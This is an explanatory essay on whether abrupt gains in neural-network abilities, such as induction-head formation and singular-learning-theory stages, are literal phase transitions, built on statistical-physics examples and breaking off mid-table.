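# Phase transitions in physics as an analogy for sudden gains in AI capability

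## Phase transitions in physics, and what would count as one in learning

A phase transition is a change in the large-scale behaviour of a physical system at a particular value of some condition, such as temperature or pressure. Water freezes at 0 °C, and iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. Physicists began applying the mathematics of such changes to neural networks in the 1980s, and many machine-learning researchers now use the term for almost any abrupt improvement in a network's abilities. The claim is that some AI abilities appear the way water freezes, emerging within a narrow range of training or scale after a long stretch of little change.

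In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out that an ability that appears without warning could move a model into a higher risk class before its developers have prepared. They also note the rival view that some of these abrupt improvements are artefacts of how researchers score the models. The neutral term *jump* here means any abrupt change in a measured curve, whatever its cause.

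A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its *weights*. *Training* changes the weights in many small steps to lower the *loss*, the network's error on its training examples. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Researchers have applied the vocabulary of physics mostly to two jumps. One is the sudden formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The other is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data.

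### A magnet in one equation

The simplest system with a phase transition is an idealised magnet of N atoms, each pointing up or down. Its magnetisation m is the average direction, which is 1 if every atom points up, −1 if every atom points down, and 0 if the two directions balance. In the *mean-field* version, every atom interacts equally with every other, so the interactions depend only on m. Temperature is the *control parameter*, the quantity an experimenter varies to move the system from one phase to another. Magnetisation is the *order parameter*, a number that measures the order present and so distinguishes the phases.

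Two effects pull m in opposite directions. Aligned atoms have lower energy, but there are far more ways to be disordered. With 100 atoms, exactly one arrangement has all of them pointing up, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have half up and half down. The balance between the two comes from the Boltzmann distribution, which Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, derives as the least presumptuous distribution with a given average energy. Under it, the probability of an arrangement falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. At very high temperature all arrangements are equally likely; at very low temperature only those of lowest energy remain. Adding up all the arrangements that share the same m gives a score for that m, the *free energy* per atom:

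f(m) = e(m) − T s(m)

Here e is the energy per atom, T is the temperature, and s is the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, divided by N. The m with the lowest free energy dominates. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) sets out how the loss takes the place of the energy in learning. The entropy then counts settings of the weights.

For the mean-field magnet the energy per atom is −T_c m²/2, where T_c is a fixed critical temperature. Setting the slope of f to zero gives

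m = tanh(m/t), with t = T/T_c

*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) uses the same equation with different symbols. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at the origin. So m = 0 is always a solution, and for t above 1 it is the only one, which means the hot magnet has no magnetisation. Below t = 1 two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, and both have lower free energy than m = 0. Their size is about 0.17 at t = 0.99, 0.53 at t = 0.9 and 0.96 at t = 0.5.

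The magnetisation grows continuously from zero, which makes this a *second-order transition*. But the curve is vertical where it leaves zero, and cooling to just 1 per cent below the critical point produces 17 per cent of the full magnetisation. On a coarse plot, that would look like a discontinuity.

Fluctuations also grow before a second-order transition, so an observer who tracked them would know that a change was near while the average of m was still zero. For small m, the free energy divided by T_c is, up to a constant, (t − 1)m²/2 + t m⁴/12. As t falls towards 1, the first term vanishes, the free energy's minimum flattens, and m fluctuates more widely around its average. In a large magnet, the variance of m multiplied by N is t/(t − 1), which is 2 at t = 2, 11 at t = 1.1 and 101 at t = 1.01.

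### When two states swap rank

The same magnet changes abruptly if the temperature stays at t = 0.5 and the control parameter is instead an outside magnetic field h, measured in units where T_c = 1. When the field points weakly down, the free energy has its lowest minimum near m = −0.96 and a slightly higher one near m = 0.96. The two are equal at h = 0, and the one near 0.96 is lower when the field points up. The dominant magnetisation therefore jumps from about −0.96 to about 0.96 without taking any value in between. This is a *first-order transition*, as is the freezing of water.

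At the transition point the two states can *coexist*, as ice and water do at 0 °C. Away from it, the state that is no longer the lowest minimum at first remains a local minimum, stable against small disturbances. Such a state is *metastable*. In the magnet at t = 0.5, the downward state remains a local minimum until the upward field reaches about 0.27. A large magnet may flip as late as h = 0.27 when the field rises slowly, and as late as h = −0.27 when it falls, though the transition is at h = 0. Physicists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*.

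Metastability also explains why a first-order transition can happen without warning. The old state is still locally stable when the new one becomes more stable, so its average and fluctuations may both look normal. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset is then intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. That is a little too strong as a general statement, since anyone who could compute the free energy of both states could predict the transition. But ordinary measurements only sample the state the system is in.

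### Why size decides the matter

None of these changes is perfectly sharp in a finite magnet, because its averages are ratios of finite sums of smooth exponentials and so vary smoothly with temperature and field. The changes become sharper as the magnet grows. At t = 0.5 in a tiny upward field, h = 0.001, the odds in favour of the upward state are about 1.5 to 1 with 100 atoms, 46 to 1 with 1,000, and 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1 with 10,000. The range of fields over which both states have a reasonable chance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and closes to a point only in the limit of infinite N. A *phase transition* is therefore strictly defined as a change in large-scale behaviour that becomes a true discontinuity or singularity as the system grows without limit. A glass of water holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so the limit is an excellent approximation for water, but whether it is also one for a neural network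 has to be checked.

Some changes never sharpen in this way. Just above the critical temperature, at t = 1.01, moving the field from −0.001 to 0.001 moves the magnetisation from about −0.08 to 0.08. That is about 80 times the change in the field, so a plot would look steep, but the curve is smooth for any number of atoms, even infinitely many. A change like this, which may look sharp but has no singularity at any system size, is called a *crossover*.

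A steep curve at one size therefore cannot tell a transition from a crossover. A *finite-size test* can, at least in principle. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, describe it as a chain of checks, any of which can fail. The researcher first fixes what counts as the size of the system and what counts as its order parameter, then repeats the experiment at several sizes and looks for a common point around which the change sharpens. A standard tool for this is the Binder cumulant,

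U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets denote averages over repeated measurements. For a large magnet, U is close to 0 in the disordered phase, because m then scatters around zero in a bell curve. It is close to 2/3 in the ordered phase, where m is nearly always one of two opposite values. Larger systems come closer to both limits, so their curves are steeper, and at a genuine transition the curves for different sizes cross near one value of the control parameter.

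The next check is whether the peak in the fluctuations keeps growing as a power of the size, which favours a transition, or levels off, which favours a crossover. It makes sense to ask whether the transition is first-order or second-order only after this check. Bi and colleagues contrast this procedure with the habit of declaring a transition after fitting an S-shaped curve to a single training run, which they regard as far from sufficient. Their procedure shares a weakness with every extrapolation, since it will mistake a crossover for a transition if the peak levels off only beyond the largest size tested.

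### A learning problem with a literal phase transition

At least one learning problem meets the strict definition. It involves a *perceptron*, the simplest neural network, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the sum. In this problem, each weight can only be +1 or −1. One perceptron, the "teacher", labels a set of random inputs, and another, the "student", has to recover the teacher's weights from those labels. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap R between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The student's error on new inputs is arccos(R)/π.

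Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, works through the version in which training is very noisy, equivalent to a high temperature. The free energy (divided by the temperature) is then

α · arccos(R)/π − s(R)

with α now standing for examples per weight divided by the temperature. The first term is the error, and s(R) is the same entropy as in the magnet, since both count choices between two values. Perfect learning, R = 1, has zero error but zero entropy too, because only one setting of the weights achieves it. Imperfect students make errors but are exponentially numerous. While data are scarce, the numerous students have the lower free energy. At α ≈ 1.69 the two minima swap rank, and the error drops from about 30 per cent straight to zero. The imperfect state then lingers as a metastable minimum until α ≈ 2.08. Biehl notes that such states can delay training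 considerably, and that simulations have shown the matching hysteresis.

Without noise, the transition comes at a different place, and the two scales of α are not comparable. In 1990 Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, used statistical physics to find that the student's error can fall discontinuously to zero. The threshold is usually given as 1.245 examples per weight, as in *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022). The calculations relied on the replica method, which had no rigorous justification at the time. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight, almost certainly only the teacher's weights fit all the examples if the student is large. It took until 2017 for Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, in *Optimal Errors and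 Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, to prove the physicists' formula in the limit where the numbers of weights and examples go to infinity together. Their numerical evaluation of it puts the jump at about 1.249; the small difference from 1.245 does not affect the argument.

A rough calculation shows why the change is abrupt. In a perceptron with 10,000 weights, a student with just one wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on about 0.6 per cent of inputs, so it would make about 79 mistakes over 12,450 examples. A student that is nearly correct will therefore almost never fit all the data. Just below the threshold, the many students that still fit are rather poor and far from the teacher, and once the data have ruled them out, only the teacher's weights remain.

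With continuous weights, the student can approach the teacher in arbitrarily small steps, and the jump disappears. In the noisy version, with weights of fixed total length but otherwise unconstrained, Biehl's formula gives an error of 40 per cent at α = 1, 10 per cent at α = 10 and 1 per cent at α = 100. Barbier and colleagues likewise find a smooth decline in the noise-free case when some of the weights are zero and the rest are drawn from a bell curve. So the same architecture on much the same task may or may not have a transition, depending on what values its weights can take. Larger networks can have transitions even without discrete weights, because they offer other ways for two kinds of solution to compete.

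Barbier and colleagues also analysed an efficient learning algorithm for this model, generalised approximate message passing, and found that it needs about 1.493 examples per weight to generalise perfectly. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data already determine the answer, but the algorithm stays in the inferior state. They knew of no efficient method that did better in that interval and tended to think none existed. So even when a phase transition has been proved, a learner's visible improvement can occur at a different amount of data.

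### A jump in time is something else

In the perceptron calculation, each value of α stands for a separate student, examined after it has settled, so the calculation does not involve time. Most of the jumps that machine-learning researchers report instead occur during a single network's training run, when its performance rises sharply at a certain step.

A sudden change over time can accompany a phase transition without showing where the transition lies. Clean, undisturbed water can be supercooled, staying liquid well below 0 °C because the liquid is metastable there. It then freezes within moments when a crystal forms around a speck of dust or someone knocks the bottle. The underlying first-order transition is at 0 °C on the temperature axis, but the moment of freezing depends on the dust or the knock.

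A long plateau followed by a sudden rise can also occur without a phase transition. Suppose a quantity x starts at one millionth and grows at the rate x(1 − x), as an infection does in a closed population. It stays below one half for almost 14 units of time, and for most of that time it is too small to notice. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes only 4.4 units. Starting from a millionth of a millionth doubles the wait but doesn't change the length of the climb, so the rise looks even steeper on a plot of the whole run. The system has a single variable, no size to increase and no competing states, and its smooth growth law never changes.

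Training steps and data are sometimes hard to separate, because in many runs every step uses new examples. The step count then tracks the amount of data, which is a legitimate control parameter. But the network at a given step may not have settled into the state that its data so far would favour, just as the water in the bottle has not settled into its favoured state.

Anyone who calls a jump in learning a phase transition should be able to answer five questions.

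1. **What is the control parameter?** Temperature and examples per weight qualify. Elapsed training time does not qualify by itself.
2. **What is the order parameter?** Pei applies the term "phase transition" to sudden changes in a network's predictions, yet finds no counterpart to the order parameter in a table matching neural networks to magnets. Bi and colleagues argue that loss and accuracy will not do, because they say nothing of how the network represents its inputs. In the perceptron that objection has little force, since there the error is a direct function of the overlap.
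3. **What counts as size?** In the perceptron it is the number of weights, with the number of examples growing in step. Simply adding layers to a network may produce a different kind of system, where the test needs a bigger one of the same kind.
4. **Does the change sharpen around a common point as the size grows?** If it does not, it is a crossover, however steep it looks.
5. **What is the order of the transition?** Two coexisting states and hysteresis point to first order, and an order parameter that grows continuously from zero, with fluctuations that swell beforehand, points to second order.

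## The sudden formation of induction heads

The best-documented jump in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. It happens early and is large enough to show in the overall loss. Researchers understand the resulting mechanism well enough to break it down into its parts.

An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text reads "Ms Quill opened the letter. Then Ms", and each word is one token. The two heads predict "Quill" in three steps.

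1. At every position, a *previous-token head* attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the vector (the list of numbers) that the model holds for that position. The vector at "Quill" now also encodes the fact that "Ms" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Ms", with this added information at all earlier positions. The match is at "Quill", so the head attends there.
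3. The induction head copies what it attends to, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

An attention head scores a pair of positions using only the vectors at those two positions. The induction head can't match "Ms" at "Quill" until an earlier head has added "Ms" to the vector there, so an ordinary model needs at least two layers for this circuit. The same rule works for any tokens, even a name that never occurred in training.

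### The phase change in 34 models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 study by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, makes the case for a sudden change. They analysed snapshots saved during the training of 34 transformers, the standard architecture for language models. The largest had 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they fed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one at its earlier occurrence, and raised the probability of that token coming next. Because the sequence was random, the heads could not rely on word pairs the model had memorised.

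They also measured *in-context learning*, a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a text, with no change to its weights. Their score is the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training it was below 0.15 nats (natural-logarithm units of loss), then it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with 1.16 times at 0.15 nats. The score rose between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, though the paper's notes on its small models put the rise at 1 to 3 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues call the event the *phase change*.

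The loss curve has a bump in this window. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster, which happens at no other point in training. Since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump means that many predictions changed. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

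All this is correlation, so the researchers also intervened. One-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, had shown neither induction heads nor the phase change. That is weak evidence, since one-layer models may differ from deeper ones in many ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the *key*, the vector that each position offers for matching, by mixing in the key of the position before:

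new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys a single layer can do the matching without a previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 *ablations*, in each of which the researchers removed one head and measured the model again. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The result was less clear in small models with MLP layers as well, which process each position separately, because attention heads and MLP layers can interact. A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published as a comment on the paper, supports the account of the circuit. In a two-layer model, Scherlis replaced the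 previous-token head's attention with an idealised pattern, which avoided 99 per cent of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. A simple approximation to the induction head's attention avoided only about 65 per cent, so real induction heads do rather more than the three steps above.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that, for large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational. They ran no ablations at full scale, trained each model once, and had about 15 snapshots per large model. They also name a plausible confound. The models may learn to combine layers in general when induction heads form, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

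They are just as cautious in comparing the change with physics, describing it as "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". Melting is a first-order transition, but they plot the change against training progress and do not look for coexistence or hysteresis. Their induction-head score would make a reasonable order parameter, but that answers only one of the five questions.

### Gradual parts, sudden whole

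The structure of the circuit may explain the abruptness more simply. A previous-token head does little to reduce the loss if no later head uses its output, and an induction head has nothing to match without that output. Improving either head therefore helps much only once the other has partly formed.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in a two-layer model trained on handwritten characters. Each example showed two labelled characters, then an unlabelled character from one of the same two classes. The labels were assigned at random in each example, so the model could answer only by using the context. For a while it guessed between the two labels shown and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

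To find the cause, Singh and colleagues held selected internal values fixed throughout training and watched how the rest of the network developed. They identified three subcircuits that each evolve smoothly, and concluded that their interaction may produce the seemingly discontinuous change. One subcircuit copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had tended to regard as easy.

A toy calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, its benefit is the product abc, and training reduces the loss ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient descent, a grows at the rate (1 − abc)·bc, and b and c grow in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, the product takes about 98 units of time to reach 10 per cent of its final value and only 2 more to reach 90 per cent. As with the spreading infection, the steep rise involves no phase transition.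 But here measuring the parts would give some warning, because at time 90 each has reached a tenth of its final strength, while the product is still at a thousandth of its final value.

Singh and colleagues also found that their model formed several induction heads that could substitute for one another. Accuracy was around 98 per cent when they removed the strongest head, and also when they kept only that head and removed the rest of its layer. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore make an important head look dispensable.

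### What sets the moment of onset

If the phase change were a transition driven by the amount of data, it should come at a predictable amount of data. It does come at a predictable point, but that point depends on more than the data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked the strongest induction head in each of 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They fitted three straight segments to each curve and took the first bend as the onset. The number of training tokens at that point is approximately

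N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the batch size (the number of sequences per update of the weights) and C is the context size (the number of tokens per sequence). With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.7 and 13.9, which gives 46 million tokens. Three runs with these settings and different random seeds began at about 53 million on average.

Predicted and observed onsets correlate at r = .986, but this was measured on the same 35 models used to fit the law. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it accounted for between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. The law may be less accurate for other training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues' small models were trained on about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens. For these settings the law predicts an onset near 370 million tokens, but induction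 heads began to form at about a billion. The contexts were four times as long as any in the fit, and the learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, which may account for some of the delay.

The onset of induction heads depends on batch size, which is hard to explain if it is literally a phase transition in the amount of data. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 at the same context size moved the onset from about 53 million tokens to about 426 million. If the networks had settled into the state that their data favoured, batch size should matter less. The delay probably occurs because larger batches give fewer updates per token, and so less opportunity to build the circuit. The onset still depends on batch size when measured in updates instead of tokens, but larger batches then make it earlier. It therefore depends on both how often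 the weights are updated and how much text is used for each update.

Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form. The estimated effect is close to zero, with a 95 per cent interval ranging from about a quarter earlier to a third later for a tenfold larger model. A crossover can stay at the same point as size increases, just as a phase transition does, so the finite-size test depends on whether the change becomes sharper.

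Neither study shows the window narrowing as models grow. Olsson and colleagues saved their large models only each time the number of training steps doubled. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so their snapshots could not have revealed a narrower one. Aoyama and colleagues measured how steeply the heads' scores rise and found steeper rises with longer contexts and more repetition in the text, but they do not report testing steepness against model size. Even a clear result from such a test would need careful interpretation, because their larger models have more layers as well as wider ones, and so may not be bigger systems of the same kind.

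The statistics of the text are another possible control parameter. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text and varied how often a token recurs within the context and how often it is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, they found a boundary beyond which induction heads failed to form. When 10 per cent of tokens were recurrences, heads formed if the same next token followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. This result has the form of a phase diagram, which maps which state appears under which conditions. However, the experiment used only one small architecture, so it cannot establish whether the change at the boundary is a transition or a crossover.

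### A copy task with a first-order transition

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues get closest to a literal phase transition by studying a much smaller problem. They train a network with a single attention head to output the previous token at each position, as the previous-token head does in the first half of the induction circuit. They call their head a copy head, but it is not the component that copies the final answer in the circuit of Singh and colleagues.

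The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences. Two order parameters describe the attention pattern: one measures how evenly the head attends to all positions, and the other measures how strongly it attends to the previous token. Lavie and colleagues calculate the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data, and add up the probabilities of all the weights that produce the same attention pattern. The negative logarithm of this sum serves as the free energy. It combines a term that favors small weights with a term for how well the pattern fits the data, and the second term has more influence as P increases.

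What happens next depends on the type of attention. Most language models use *softmax* attention, which turns a head's scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Softmax attention has two competing minima, one near uniform attention and one with strong copying. Near P = 300, the copying minimum becomes the lower of the two, so the favoured pattern jumps to copying and the loss drops abruptly, which makes this a first-order transition. For long sequences of length L, the threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)².

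The formula also shows why intermediate patterns are unfavourable in long sequences. Uniform attention gives the previous token a share of 1/L. The preference for small weights imposes a substantial penalty as soon as the share rises well above that, but the fit improves noticeably only once the share approaches 1/√L. With 10,000 tokens, a head that gave the previous token 0.1 per cent of its attention, ten times the uniform share, would incur much of the penalty with almost no improvement in fit.

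*Linear* attention, a simplification popular with theorists, uses the scores directly, without forcing them to add up to 1. The network then ignores the context at first. As P rises, it begins to attend equally to all positions at a second-order transition, then shifts smoothly to copying in a crossover. Lavie and colleagues put the onset of uniform attention at P ≈ 23 in their theory and at P ≈ 100 in their account of the experiments. The disagreement may be smaller than this, since they report in an appendix that the attention pattern becomes nonzero from about P = 20, and the experiments tested only a few values in this range.

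To check the theory, they trained ten networks for each value of P on sequences of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of five. The measured order parameters closely matched the predictions, though the comparison for linear attention excludes runs that ended in an inferior local minimum. Every softmax run reached the best minimum, which is a little surprising for a first-order transition because metastability should trap some runs. But the networks were trained from scratch at each value of P. A proper test for hysteresis would start with a trained network and gradually increase and decrease the amount of data.

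The theory also defines "size" unusually, as the sequence length multiplied by a scale factor that controls the noise. This product must go to infinity, while the width of the network is infinite from the start. The experiments confirm that the boundary moves as predicted when the sequence length and the vocabulary change. They do not test whether the jump sharpens as the system grows, so only the calculation supports the claim that the jump is truly discontinuous.

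The model leaves out most of what surrounds a real induction head. It has no second layer, so it lacks both the matching step and the interaction between heads. Its tokens are random rather than natural text, and it learns from supplied answers instead of predicting the next token. The axis is P rather than training time, and each value of P represents a separate network that has passed over its data many times, whereas the models of Olsson and colleagues saw every example once. The result makes it plausible that a first-order transition underlies one ingredient of the phase change, but it does not establish that the phase change itself is a first-order transition.

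### Foreseeing the change

Lavie and colleagues conclude from the softmax result that nobody can foresee a first-order transition from observable quantities. But their own formula for the threshold uses only the sequence length, the vocabulary, the noise level and the typical size of the weights, all of which an experimenter knows before training. The law of Aoyama and colleagues likewise needs only the batch size and context size. An experimenter can therefore use either result to predict where a jump will occur, even if nothing measured during training gives warning of it. Someone who knew what to look for could also start a network in the copying state and see whether it stays there, because copying is already a local minimum when the network is below the threshold but near it, though not yet the favoured one.

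Even within a single training run, the formation of the full circuit may be easier to anticipate than the one-layer theory implies. The subcircuits that Singh and colleagues studied develop smoothly before the loss drops. Aoyama and colleagues found that the attention pattern of induction heads always appeared before the models became accurate at completing repeated sequences. Part of this delay comes from measuring accuracy, which does not change while the correct token rises from last place to second among some 50,000 candidates.

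All these forecasts concern an ability that researchers had already found and analyzed. Lavie and colleagues' theory starts from the pattern that the network will eventually learn. Aoyama and colleagues derived their law from models in which induction heads had already formed, which takes little compute because a model with 50 million parameters forms them at about the same point in training as one with 7 billion. Researchers could not use small models this way to forecast an ability that appears only in the largest ones, and they have no formula for an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

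## Singular learning theory and the stages of training

Singular learning theory goes further than any other account in treating jumps in learning as literal phase transitions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for *singular* models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. In classical statistics, the posterior tightens steadily around one best setting as data accumulate, but in a singular model it can also shift to a quite different region of weights.

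The AI safety organisation Timaeus, which launched in October 2023, built a research programme called *developmental interpretability* on this theory. Its researchers try to understand the inside of a trained network by studying how it formed, much as embryologists do with organisms. They started from the premise that much of a network's important structure forms in phase transitions, and that most of the jumps seen during training are transitions in Watanabe's sense.

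### Accuracy against volume

The mechanism is the same competition as in the magnet, with loss in place of energy. After n examples, the posterior probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × loss). The probability of a whole region is the sum of the probabilities of its settings. If the best setting in the region has loss L, every term in the sum has a factor of e^(−nL), and only settings whose loss exceeds L by less than about 1/n contribute much. The total is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) times the volume of those settings.

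That volume depends on the shape of the loss around the solution. As the permitted excess ε shrinks, the volume shrinks like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Putting ε = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the region:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

A solution with a small λ is simple in that its weights need little precision. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the basic cases. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2. A direction in which the weights can move freely adds nothing to λ, and one in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance moved adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. If only the sum of two weights matters, λ is 1/2, because one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount.

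The first term of F grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only logarithmically. A simpler but less accurate solution can therefore have the lower free energy when data are scarce, but the more accurate solution has the lower free energy once there is enough data. The switch occurs where n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in L. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) classifies this kind of switch as a first-order *Bayesian transition*.

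### From pentagon to hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network with only 18 weights. The network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and then reconstruct the original six. Each input has an arrow in a plane and a bias, which is an adjustable constant. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows form a hexagon.

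The pentagon has λ = 7 and L = 0.06874, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and L = 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias), each of which adds 1/2. The swap from the pentagon to the hexagon should come at about 445 examples, where n/ln n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73.

Chen and colleagues add a constant term for the prior, which favours small weights. The term counts against the hexagon by 2.75 because its arrows are longer, and this moves the predicted crossover to n = 601. When they sampled the posterior directly, with ten random datasets at each n, the hexagon became dominant between n = 600 and n = 700.

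This agreement is good but somewhat fragile. The constant shifts the threshold by a third, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are poorly understood; they keep only the prior's contribution. Their printed probability model also puts a factor of 1/2 before the squared error, but their L omits it. With the factor included, the same calculation would put the swap near 1,316. The match therefore holds only if the sampler used the squared error without the 1/2, which cannot be determined from the paper.

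The change is also far from abrupt. On the two-term formula, the odds in favour of the hexagon grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) when n increases by a fraction

1/(Δλ(ln n − 1))

where Δλ is the difference in λ. Here that is 13 per cent. If these were the only two solutions, the hexagon's probability would rise from 10 to 90 per cent between about 310 and 570 examples, or between 480 and 720 with the constant included.

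By the formula, if a larger version of the problem doubled the differences in both λ and L, the threshold would stay where it is and the relative width of the switch would halve, just as a magnet's transition narrows with more atoms. A larger n alone narrows the switch very little. With Δλ still at 1.5, the relative width at a threshold of a million examples would be 5 per cent. A finite-size test would need a family of networks in which Δλ grows with size. Chen and colleagues did not run one, so their result demonstrates a change of rank between two states but not a discontinuity in the limit of infinite size.

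### What gradient training does instead

The posterior is a distribution over all possible weights, but a training run follows a single setting. Chen and colleagues therefore separately define a *dynamical transition* as a move during training from near one critical point (a place where the loss is flat) to near another. In their runs, long plateaus in the loss matched the polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose with each drop between plateaus.

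The same solutions thus appear in both processes, but the moves between them differ. Chen and colleagues never saw the pentagon turn into the hexagon during gradient training. They trained on 1,000 examples, and at that sample size their formula, with the constant included, gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon. They suggest that the move may be improbable at any given step, which would make the pentagon a metastable state.

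The opposite mismatch also occurs. Some runs went from the pentagon to a variant with the same arrows but a positive sixth bias, which has λ = 8.5 and L = 0.0618. By the formula, that swap should occur near 1,600 examples, but the networks made the move with 1,000. So even where both kinds of transition exist, they need not coincide.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, in which each dynamical transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions at some amount of data. Their free-energy curves support this for all but two of the dynamical transitions they observed, and are inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis can't be used to predict when a transition will occur in training.

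A rival account explains the timing with saddle points instead of a posterior. A *saddle point* is a flat place where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Near one, a small displacement δ along a falling direction grows exponentially at some rate μ, so the loss barely changes for a time of about (1/μ) ln(1/δ) and then falls quickly. In deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, training passes near a series of saddle points and learns the strongest patterns in the data first.

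The two accounts differ on what should shift a jump. With the data fixed, starting ten times closer to the saddle should delay the escape by ln(10)/μ. A Bayesian transition depends on the number of examples, not on the starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents both accounts and notes that the role of saddle points in how attention heads specialise remains unsettled in realistic transformers.

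Saddle points can also accompany a change of rank. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a handwritten-digit classifier while gradually increasing a penalty β on large weights. They let the network converge at each value, so β is a proper control parameter. The error jumped at five main values of β, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave indistinguishable curves.

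Ersoy and colleagues attribute these jumps to two minima, separated by a saddle, that switch which has the lower loss. They note that the jump typically comes after the point where the two losses are equal, a delay that metastability would produce. But their experiments use only one architecture, with two layers of 128 units, so they don't test whether the jumps sharpen with size. They also don't test for hysteresis, because they raise the penalty without lowering it again.

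### Ten stages in two transformers

Realistic networks have too many solutions to list, so researchers estimate λ along the training run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression from examples in its context. At each saved snapshot, a sampler takes noisy steps around the current weights while a pull keeps it nearby. The estimate is

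λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the snapshot)

where β is now an inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. If the weights can vary in many ways without harm, the average loss stays low and so does the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of λ̂ against the logarithm of training time and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages each for the language model (LM) and the regression model (LR).

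| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
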